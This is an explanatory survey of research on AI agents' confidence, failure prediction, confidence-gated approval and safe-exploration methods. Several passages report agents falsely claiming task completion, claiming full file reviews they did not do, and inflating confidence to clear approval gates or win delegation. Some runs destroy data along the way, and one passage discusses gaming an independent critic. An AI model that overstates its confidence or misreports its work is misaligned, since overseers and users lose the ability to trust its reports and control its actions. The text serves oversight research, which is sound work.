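Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tracked how confident models were during long research tasks. Five open-weight models, with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, answered 646 questions by searching the web and reading pages. Most questions were in English or Chinese and about facts that are hard to find online. The rest came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and gave a confidence score at every step.

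At the end of a run, agents' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the measures based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. A gate that flagged every run with stated confidence below 90% would catch 96% of failures at the halfway point, but only 64% of flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, it would catch 76% of failures, and 88% of flagged runs would be failures.

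One reason is that agents often abandon a line of search. On the English web questions, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of direction, and the average run had 8.5 of them. Confidence in a search that the agent later drops is weak evidence about its final answer. In one model's runs, AUROC was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last change of direction and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. This increase held for easy, medium and hard questions. But nobody can tell which change of direction is the last until the run is over.

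Confidence was also high in absolute terms, averaging 77% at the halfway point, while only 31% of runs succeeded. That gap is hard to interpret because the main prompt asked whether the current step would find useful information, which can happen in a run that fails. The finding about ranking is more secure, because confidence was still a weak predictor until near the end when the researchers asked one of the models about its chance of reaching the right final answer.

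When a warning of failure comes late in web research, the main loss is computing time, because searching and reading change very little. The agent can finish, report low confidence and start again. Li and colleagues found that restarting this way produced more correct answers than pausing mid-run to reflect, in a similar number of steps.

An agent that edits files or sends messages may do damage before its confidence becomes informative. A gate at the end of the run can stop anyone from using a bad result, but it cannot restore a deleted database. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that some runs that count as solved delete data or corrupt systems along the way, so even an accurate prediction of success would not be enough. Designers therefore have to restrict irreversible actions before the run starts.

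The warning may come earlier in tasks where actions have lasting effects. On the command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.0, confidence scores from three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that changes to files limit what an agent can do later, so its early confidence is more relevant to the outcome. In the web tasks, a separate model that monitored runs for signs such as repeated failed searches also helped. Halfway through one agent's runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

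### Training confidence on eventual outcomes

The models in these experiments gave their estimates without extra training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to give better estimates. The agent, a small model (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters), stated at every step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Its tasks were simulated household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop).

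When an attempt ended, the training procedure compared each stated confidence c with the outcome Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The squared error (c − Y)² is called the Brier score, and lower values are better. If the true probability of success is p, the average reward is

p × [1 − (c − 1)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If p is 0.3, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 0.3, 0.43 for stating 0.9 and 0.70 for stating 0. With a reward based on the plain difference, 1 − |c − Y|, the average would be 0.58 for stating 0.3 and 0.70 for stating 0, so the agent would learn to state 0 instead of the true probability.

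Hathidara trained four versions of the agent live on ALFWorld with different variants of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare, as average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have almost no calibration error.

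None of the four versions used the Brier reward alone. One added a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to keep the confidence c away from 0 and 1, which moves the confidence that maximizes expected reward from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. When p is 5.7%, that confidence is about 18%. This version's average confidence was 16%, so the bonus probably accounts for most of its remaining calibration error.

AUROC rose too. The table gives results from training on recorded attempts, with success as the outcome to predict.

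| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence with both factored out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained confidence. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a high step number is a sign of failure, but it appears only late in an attempt. Training did add predictive information beyond step number and output length, since the untrained confidence was close to chance in every environment once those two were factored out. The WebShop results depend on only about 20 successful steps.

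The first three steps of a live run are a better test, because step number alone predicts nothing there. On these steps, training raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. The AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be chance.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

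A predictor can get a high AUROC by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and another that it solved in one of ten. If a predictor gives every attempt at the easier task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the harder one a 90% chance, its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Its AUROC within either task is 0.50, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score.

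Most of Hathidara's improvement came from the agent learning to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. Its early confidence did not become significantly better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task (AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after). It did on TextWorld, but this may be partly because the trained agent stated its confidence in the required format more often.

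Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested several failure monitors on tasks that agents had attempted repeatedly. Early in a run, AUROC within a task was about 0.50 to 0.55. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget and estimated that stopping runs early would become worthwhile at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal grew stronger later in a run but was weaker for more capable models. Across 17 models, AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and slightly below 0.50 for the two strongest.

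Their results also suggest caution about the figures for "halfway through" a run. Nobody knows when a run is halfway through until it ends, so a checkpoint defined that way can leak information about the run's final length. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns. Kaddour and colleagues defined their checkpoints as fractions of the run, as did Li and colleagues.

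*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can predict failure from the first round of interaction, and that stopping those runs saves computing time. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' classifiers of this kind averaged only about 0.51 within tasks, and they suspect that successful early predictions may reflect task difficulty.

Recognising hard tasks before a run starts is still valuable. In the replays, choosing tasks by estimated difficulty led to up to 3.5 times as many solved tasks as taking them in turn. The evidence is therefore stronger for controlling which tasks an agent may attempt than for controlling when to interrupt it.

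### Newer models

The three models Kaddour and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and Hathidara's were small. In later tests, overconfidence is still common but no longer universal. In *AgentTime*, a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points.

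Opus 5 could still greatly overestimate its score. When it and Sol tried to rebuild the programming language PHP, both guessed they would score around 70%, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. Raising all of Opus 5's estimates would make most of them more accurate but would worsen its PHP estimate.

Results from robot-control tests are also mixed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts, compared with 37% and 29% for Opus 5 in two software set-ups. The remaining attempts were not all false claims of success, because some hit a limit on time or tool calls before the model reported anything. Astra's figure is based on only 20 failures, and it did much worse on the harder tasks of *RoboQuest* (2026), where it almost always submitted its work as finished but only 27% of its submissions were correct. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 16% of submissions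 were correct. For Claude Opus 5.5, 30% were correct, and it often stopped without submitting.

Agents sometimes claim to have completed a task when they already have evidence that they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, Claude Code ended 82% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 71% of its own. A check that used only the last camera images, which the agents had already received, identified 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

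Written reports have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents given files to review left at least one required file entirely unread in 68% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a full review or didn't mention the gap.

These tests examined what agents reported at the end of a task, so they provide little evidence about agents' confidence partway through. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict in stronger models, which is the main reason to expect mid-run warnings to remain weak.

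Past results may predict an agent's success better than the agent's own opinion of its work. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated the chance of success from records of earlier runs. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, these estimates had an average AUROC of 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. The method made its estimates after the agent had finished, and some of its advantage may come from recognising hard tasks. It also needs earlier runs with known outcomes, which a new system doesn't have.

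## What happens when a system gains freedom by reporting confidence?

The systems in the last two sections gave unreliable estimates because they could not tell how likely they were to fail. A system that knows its chances exactly can also give a gate misleading numbers. If reporting high confidence lets the system act without approval, and its training rewards it for acting, it may earn the most reward by reporting a confidence higher than its true probability of success. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation a confidence-gated decision problem.

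### When overstating pays

In their model, a system chooses an action and reports a probability r that it will succeed. The overseer cannot see the true probability p, and approves the action with probability q(r), which depends only on the report. A refused action earns nothing. The system also pays a Brier penalty for inaccurate reports. Leaving out a term that the report cannot change, its expected payoff is

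payoff = v × q(r) − w × (r − p)²

Here v is the value to the system of acting without approval, and w is the weight its training puts on calibration.

Suppose the overseer approves every report of at least t, and p is below t. An honest report earns 0, while a report of exactly t earns v − w(t − p)². The system therefore does better by overstating whenever

v > w × (t − p)²

If the true probability is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.9, the penalty for reporting 0.9 is only 0.2² = 0.04 times the calibration weight. The system therefore scores higher by overstating its confidence whenever acting is worth more than 4% of that weight. Reporting above 0.9 doesn't help, because it increases the penalty and brings no extra approval.

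When v equals w, even an action that is certain to fail is worth reporting at 0.9, because the penalty of 0.81w is less than v. This assumes that acting is equally valuable whether or not it succeeds. If only successful actions earn a reward, v shrinks along with p, and the incentive to report 0.9 is weaker for the actions least likely to succeed.

An overseer might try to avoid the problem with an approval rule that rises smoothly. The best report is then where a small increase adds as much approval value as penalty, so v × q′(r) = 2w(r − p), where q′ is the slope of the rule. This gives

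r = p + (v / 2w) × q′(r)

The table compares the two kinds of rule when v is 5% of w. The gradual rule is a logistic curve that approves 50% of reports at 0.9, 27% at 0.85 and 2% at 0.7.

| True probability | Best report, fixed threshold at 0.9 | Best report, gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The gradual rule almost removes the overstatement at 0.70, where the curve is nearly flat, but it makes things worse at 0.85. An action with that probability now has a 73% chance of approval instead of 27%. The gradual rule also rewards overstatement at 0.95, where the fixed threshold did not. Lovén and colleagues prove that honesty stays optimal for every p only if the approval rule ignores the report and therefore no longer works as a gate.

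### Correcting for the overstatement

Economists and computer scientists knew about this conflict before anyone applied it to AI agents. Boutilier (2012) studied an expert with a personal interest in the decision based on their forecast. A decision-maker who knows the expert's preferences can restore honesty with a compensating payment. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a charge of exactly v for every approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) derives this charge, but points out that an agent has no budget to pay it from and that training may already have fixed the agent's rewards. Developers who control the training could leave out the reward for autonomy, but any reward for finished tasks would have a similar effect, because the agent can't finish a task that is refused.

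Lovén and Tarkoma's own proposal is to let the system overstate its confidence and raise the approval threshold to compensate. If the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and v/w is 0.09, the threshold should be 0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7. For an action at exactly 40%, the penalty for reporting 0.7 cancels the value of approval. The system therefore reports 0.7 or more for better actions and reports honestly on worse ones, so the overseer approves the right actions even though many of the reports are wrong.

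This leaves very little room when the standard is high, because no report can exceed 1. With a Brier penalty, v/w can be at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for a 90% standard, and 0.0001 for a 99% standard. At the v/w of 5% used in the table, no threshold can enforce a 90% standard. The overseer could approve reports of 1 only a fifth of the time, which would block the bad actions but also refuse 80% of the good ones. A logarithmic penalty would work better, since it grows without limit as a wrong report approaches certainty. With the same weights, it could enforce the 90% standard with a threshold of about 0.97.

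In either case, the overseer has to know v/w, which depends on the system's training. The inflated numbers would also mislead anyone else who relied on them, such as a clinician reading a triage score.

### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues' trilemma is that a system cannot have maximum helpfulness, calibration and autonomy at the same time. Maximum helpfulness means always choosing the action with the highest reward, maximum calibration means reporting the true probability for every action, and maximum autonomy means that the overseer approves everything. The proof uses a case where the best action has a 70% chance of success but the overseer requires 90%. A system that is both helpful and calibrated chooses that action and reports 70%, so the overseer refuses.

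When a system's confidence in the best action is below a fixed threshold, it has three options. It can report its confidence honestly and accept the refusal, overstate its confidence to get permission, or choose a safer action that clears the threshold honestly, as when a coding agent repairs one function instead of rewriting a module. The last option requires a sufficiently safe action for every task.

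The theorem requires that some tasks have a best action that falls below the threshold, and that the system meet a stricter standard of calibration than usual. Suppose half of a system's actions have a 99% chance of success and half have an 85% chance. If it reports 92% for all of them, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and always clears a 90% threshold, but its reports don't show which actions are risky. Lovén and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the report for each action to be accurate.

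None of this is an argument against gates. The overseer installed the gate to refuse actions that fall short of the standard, such as one with 70% confidence when the standard is 90%. If only a tenth of tasks fall below the standard, an honest system can still handle the rest alone. Developers can also accept a little less of each property instead of giving one up. The trilemma would hold even for a system with no motive to overstate its confidence. The payoff calculation is more worrying because it gives a reason to expect that training will sacrifice calibration.

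### Choosing among outputs

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, using 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. For each task, they sampled up to 32 outputs and kept the one with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier penalty with a bonus for confidence above the threshold. They ran 540 configurations, combining six sample sizes, six ratios of bonus to penalty, three thresholds and five random seeds. They measured accuracy, the Brier penalty, how many outputs exceeded the confidence threshold, and how far confidence exceeded the model's usual success rate on tasks where that rate was below the threshold.

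Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 outputs cut the average Brier penalty from about 0.55 to 0.27. A bonus weighted four times as heavily as calibration raised the penalty to about 0.39, undoing roughly two-fifths of the improvement. Confidence also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's success rate was below 70%, 66% of the chosen outputs had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program took the first output or picked one at random.

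All five of the researchers' predictions held for this model and for two others, gemma2:9b and yi:9b. One prediction was that confidence would be more inflated on hard tasks than on easy ones. The same difference appeared when the program chose at random, so it reflects the models' ordinary overconfidence and is not evidence about the gate.

Choosing among a model's outputs, unlike training, leaves the model unchanged. The program had the correct answers and calculated every payoff, so it was almost bound to choose outputs above the threshold once they earned a bonus. The experiment shows that the effect can be large with real models' outputs, but not that a model would learn to overstate its confidence. It also measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote. The researchers had tried asking the model to state its confidence as a number, but the stated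 confidence was then 100% in 93% of the chosen outputs and 95% in the rest.

A model in training would have to find the most rewarding report by trial and error. With a threshold at 0.9, moving from an honest 0.70 to 0.75 adds a penalty and brings no extra autonomy, so a learner that changes its reports only slightly may stay honest. One that tries a wide range of reports can discover that reporting 0.9 brings more reward overall. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for reports with certain symmetric random variation, training pushes an honest system's reports upwards however small the reward for autonomy. They also give examples with skewed variation where training leaves honest reports unchanged or lowers them. They did not test any of this by training a model.

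### Does ordinary training produce overstatement?

Language models become overconfident in training even without a gate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises evidence that models are generally well calibrated after learning to predict text, but become significantly less so in the later stages that teach them to follow instructions and please human raters.

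Rewarding correct answers can have the same effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy rose, but so did its confidence in wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) attributes such problems to rewards that do not penalise guessing. Adding a reward for calibrated confidence fixed much of the problem without substantially reducing accuracy.

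That result fits the theory, since those models were scored for accuracy and gained nothing from reporting high confidence. By contrast, for Hathidara's agent, described in the previous section, a small bonus that depended on stated confidence was enough to move the best report away from the true probability.

A calibration reward can still fail if a model almost always states the same confidence, because training then has few alternatives to compare. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence values. This improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

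None of these experiments rewarded a model for getting past a gate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It put a language model in a game where the model earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. The user saw only the model's confidence report and the results of earlier delegated tasks. In one version, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so any false report had to come from the incentive. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on only about 2% of those it would probably complete.

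In another version, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points inside it. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaging 29 points higher for right answers outside the game but only 14 points higher inside it. Among answers given at least 90% confidence, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% inside it.

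In the version with known probabilities, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of the possible gain from delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports could recover less than a third of that loss, because the model often gave a hard task and an easy one the same report.

The model's incentive in the game came from a prompt, and there was no explicit penalty for inaccuracy. The game therefore shows that a model will exaggerate when this serves a goal it was given, but not that training with a gate would create that goal.

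### Commitment and separation of roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy to keep helpfulness and calibration. One is commitment, in which the overseer decides in advance which actions the system may take on its own, and a competent person or system handles the rest. The system must report its confidence honestly and hand over any task that falls below the threshold, and an enforcement mechanism blocks it if it doesn't.

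The proof's weakness is that it assumes this enforcement. An overseer can check whether an action is on a permitted list, but not whether a report of 90% should have been 70%, since the true probability is hidden. But if a system reports 90% on many similar tasks, the overseer can use about 150 outcomes to distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 70%, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other. The same test needs about 2,400 outcomes to detect an overstatement of 5 points. So the permitted list is useful because it does not depend on the system's honesty, while the promise to report truthfully adds little unless someone can verify it.

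Separating the roles means giving the job of reporting confidence to a second model, a critic, that is trained only for accuracy. The critic gains nothing from approval, so it scores best by reporting the true probability. But the proof assumes that the critic can estimate that probability as well as the acting system can. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, reviewers built on the same model as the coding agent could barely tell working patches from broken ones, so even honest reports from such a critic would be of little use to a gate.

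A critic's Brier score can also make it look better than it is. If its errors are typically about 5 percentage points, they add only 0.05² = 0.0025 to its Brier penalty, but any action within about 5 points of the threshold could end up on the wrong side. Halving the errors cuts the added penalty to a quarter but only halves the number of wrong decisions, so developers should test the critic's decisions near the threshold as well as its overall score.

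The acting system still benefits from approval, so although it can no longer raise the reported confidence directly, it may learn to produce work that looks convincing to the critic. Lovén and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that the system always chooses the best action. Developers can also undermine the critic's independence by keeping whichever critic lets the most tasks through, which brings back the reward for high confidence.

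### Using outcomes instead of reports

An overseer could ignore confidence reports and give a system more freedom only when its record justifies it. The system would then gain nothing by overstating its confidence. But a 90% success rate across a group of tasks does not show which tasks the system will fail. A system could also improve its record by avoiding hard tasks.

Combining a track record with confidence reports doesn't guarantee honesty either. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never a stable outcome of a two-round version of their game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the system could overstate its confidence without damaging its reputation. A system with a strong reputation can overstate most freely because it will keep getting work after a failure.

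Records are also incomplete, because an overseer usually sees an outcome only when an action goes ahead. Lovén and colleagues' model avoids this by scoring every report, including those for refused actions. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring only the chosen option can reward false forecasts, even from an expert with no interest in the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert who earns money by improving the forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance.

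If the expert says so, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert instead lies and says that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert gets paid for improving the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that rewarding honest forecasts in such cases requires the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, even options that look bad. Rarely chosen options then count for more in the scoring to make up for their rarity. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that this makes rewards erratic and can cause large losses. An overseer could hardly approve one in every hundred requests to delete a database just to keep an agent's forecasts honest.

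Chen and colleagues also show that a decision-maker can avoid random choices by paying a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. The 2023 paper's alternative is to score forecasts of something that can be observed whichever option the decision-maker chooses. For a coding agent, that could be whether a patch passes tests in an isolated copy of the software. The overseer can run these tests before deciding whether to approve the patch, which would provide outcomes even for refused patches at little risk. The agent would still have a reason to overstate its confidence if approval were valuable to it, but the overseer could remove that reason by basing approval on the test results.

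## Can a new policy be limited without trusting its own confidence?

Engineers who can't trust a system's confidence can limit how far it departs from behaviour with a good safety record. They might let a machine try only settings close to ones that have worked, or cap how often a new policy takes actions that an older, safe policy rarely took. Both approaches need a safe starting point and some assumption about what happens beyond it.

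### Trying only settings that pass a pessimistic test

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a machine or treatment while avoiding harmful ones. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord to help people recover from injuries, where some stimulation patterns could hurt the patient. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller.

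The user supplies at least one safe setting and a threshold score, h, that every setting SafeOpt tries has to reach. Each trial gives a noisy score, which the algorithm uses to update a Gaussian process. This model predicts an average score and a standard deviation for every setting, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average gives a pessimistic estimate. SafeOpt also assumes that the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings. A new setting therefore counts as safe if some setting already in the safe set satisfies

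pessimistic estimate − L × distance ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 50, L is 4, and the pessimistic estimate at a safe setting is 62. Every setting within 3 units of that setting is then safe, because 62 − 4 × 3 = 50. If more trials raise the pessimistic estimate to 66, the safe range grows to 4 units.

SafeOpt tries the setting with the most uncertain score among those in the safe set that might be the best or might enlarge the set. Unlike Kahn and colleagues' planner, it runs some trials purely to learn. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. It may never reach a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

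### When the model of the function is wrong

The proof requires the true scores to stay within the model's predicted range at every setting throughout the search. The necessary width of that range depends on the unknown function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which is larger for functions that vary more rapidly. The user must provide an upper bound on this norm before the first trial.

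Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that nobody knows how to derive such a bound from realistic knowledge of a practical problem. Every implementation they knew of used a shortcut that invalidates the guarantee, such as fixing the multiple of the standard deviation at 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function to test whether this mattered.

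| How the researchers set the predicted range | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Calculated from a norm a quarter of the true one | 1,338 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |

The calculated ranges were supposed to limit unsafe runs to 1%, or about 100. Other functions would give different numbers, but the test shows that a wrong norm can cause frequent violations even when the rest of the model is right. Choosing a very large bound to be safe may widen the predicted range so much that no new setting qualifies and the search gets stuck.

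Fiedler and colleagues proposed an alternative called LoSBO, which doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It requires a limit on the measurement noise, E, as well as the limit L on how fast the score can change. After a trial with a measured score y, a new setting is safe if

y − E − L × distance ≥ h

With a measured score of 70, noise of at most 4, and L and h as before, every setting within 4 units of the measured one is safe. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a bad model can slow the search but not make it unsafe. If both limits are correct, LoSBO is certain to avoid unsafe settings. No proof shows that it will find a good setting, but it did well in simulations.

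Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. The 2025 paper also criticizes LoSBO because its two limits are unknown in practice and L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues had already ruled out estimating L from trials, because those trials would have to be safe too.

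*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that adjusts its level of caution as results come in, so it doesn't rely on a fixed norm bound. Methods of this kind control the average rate of violations over a long run, but the first violation could still destroy the drone.

The objection to LoSBO is fair, but an engineer is more likely to know how sharply a motor responds to a change in voltage than an RKHS norm. Estimating either from data has the same weakness, because trials inside the safe set cannot reveal a sudden drop outside it unless we assume the function behaves similarly there. Plaut and colleagues' proofs, described earlier, also depend on a limit on how fast payoffs change with distance.

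### Capping the change from a safe policy

SafeOpt and LoSBO both need assumptions about how the world responds to untried settings. Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control relies instead on the probability with which each policy chooses each action. Engineers can often calculate this probability exactly, for example when the policy is a language model that they run themselves. It describes how the policy behaves, not how likely the policy is to succeed, so the method doesn't use a confidence report that a system could inflate.

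The method starts with a safe policy whose expected loss is at most a tolerance, α, that the user chooses. Running this policy produces records of situations, actions and losses. Developers train a new policy on some of the records, by any method they like, and keep the rest for calibration. They then combine the two policies, using a limit β:

capped value of an action = the smaller of (new probability) and (β × safe probability)

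Dividing the capped values by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot can pick up a box with a slow grip or a fast one. The safe policy uses the fast grip 10% of the time, and the new policy uses it 80% of the time. The slow grip never drops a box and the fast grip drops 20% of them, but the engineers don't know this.

| Limit β | Capped values (slow, fast) | Final probabilities (slow, fast) | Boxes dropped |
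|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18, 0.02 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 16% |

The smallest limit gives back the safe policy, and the largest leaves the new policy unchanged. An action can become more likely by a factor greater than β. With β at 2, the fast grip becomes five times as likely as under the safe policy, because dividing by the total raises both probabilities.

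The robot can use rejection sampling to follow the combined policy without retraining. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × safe probability / new probability, or always accepts it if that value exceeds 1. With β = 2, it always accepts the slow grip and accepts the fast grip a quarter of the time. Out of 100 draws, it would accept about 20 slow grips and 20 of the 80 fast ones, which gives the even split in the table. After each rejection it draws again, which takes extra computing time.

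A language model may have far too many possible outputs for anyone to add up all the capped values. Rejection sampling avoids this sum because it only needs the two policies' probabilities for the output just drawn.

### Estimating the risk of a policy nobody has run

To choose β, engineers need to know how much harm each combined policy would do. Importance weighting estimates this from the safe policy's records by counting each record more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the other policy would take that action:

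weight = probability under the other policy / probability under the safe policy

In the example, 1,000 records from the safe policy would include about 100 fast grips, 20 of which dropped the box. The new policy uses the fast grip eight times as often, so each of those 20 failures counts as eight. That makes 160 failures per 1,000 boxes, or 16%, which is the new policy's true failure rate.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. With 100 records, one extra dropped box would raise the estimate by 8 percentage points. With β at 2, the largest weight is 5, and the same box would raise the estimate by 5 points. The limit therefore keeps a policy's behaviour closer to the safe policy's and also makes its risk easier to estimate.

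Estimating the risk of many candidate policies and using the boldest one that looks safe favours candidates whose risk has been underestimated by chance. Suppose the highest tolerable failure rate is 10%, and engineers test 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 15%, on a separate set of 100 cases each. Each policy has about a 10% chance of failing 10 times or fewer, so the chance that at least one looks safe is about 88%. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased.

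### Choosing the limit

Prinster and colleagues adapted conformal risk control to choose the limit. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from wrong answers to other losses, such as the share of correct labels that a system misses. It adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration records, then picks the least cautious setting whose average loss is within the tolerance. The original proof requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. KnowNo's cut-off meets this condition because keeping more options never excludes the right one.

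A limit on a policy may not meet this condition. As β rises, the combined policy might first do less harm because it gives up a clumsy action, and then more because it takes up a dangerous one. Prinster and colleagues therefore search upwards from the safest limit and stop before the first one whose estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. At each step, they give the imaginary case the largest weight any action could have.

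In the warehouse example, a tolerance of 10% would allow the fast grip 50% of the time if engineers knew the true drop rate. The imaginary case reduces this to about 34% with 100 typical records and about 48% with 1,000. The robot can therefore use the fast grip more often as records accumulate, even if the recorded drop rate stays the same.

This search doesn't remove the selection problem entirely. The proven limit on expected loss is

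α + (the larger of α and B − α) × ε

where B is the worst possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, relative to its size, if one record were replaced. If the tolerance is 10%, the worst loss is 1 and ε is 2%, the guarantee is 11.8% rather than 10%. Engineers could aim for a stricter tolerance to make up the difference.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are impractical to calculate once the records come from several rounds of policies. Prinster and colleagues' software approximates them, so the evidence that it stays within its tolerance comes from experiments.

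### What the experiments found

The first experiment tested the extended version of conformal risk control on medical question answering, without limiting a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The system deleted claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, aiming to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can raise this share. If one of four claims is false and the system deletes a true one, the share goes from 25% to 33%.

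Prinster and colleagues tried 20 tolerances between 0.5% and 10%, averaging the results over 25 random splits of the data. Their method stayed within all 20 tolerances. It kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. One of these, Learn Then Test, aims for a stricter guarantee that holds with high probability. The other replaces each loss with a more pessimistic one that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The system still used the model's confidence to rank claims, but labelled outcomes set the threshold. GPT-3.5-Turbo also produced those labels, by comparing claims with reference answers, so any mistakes it made would affect the results.

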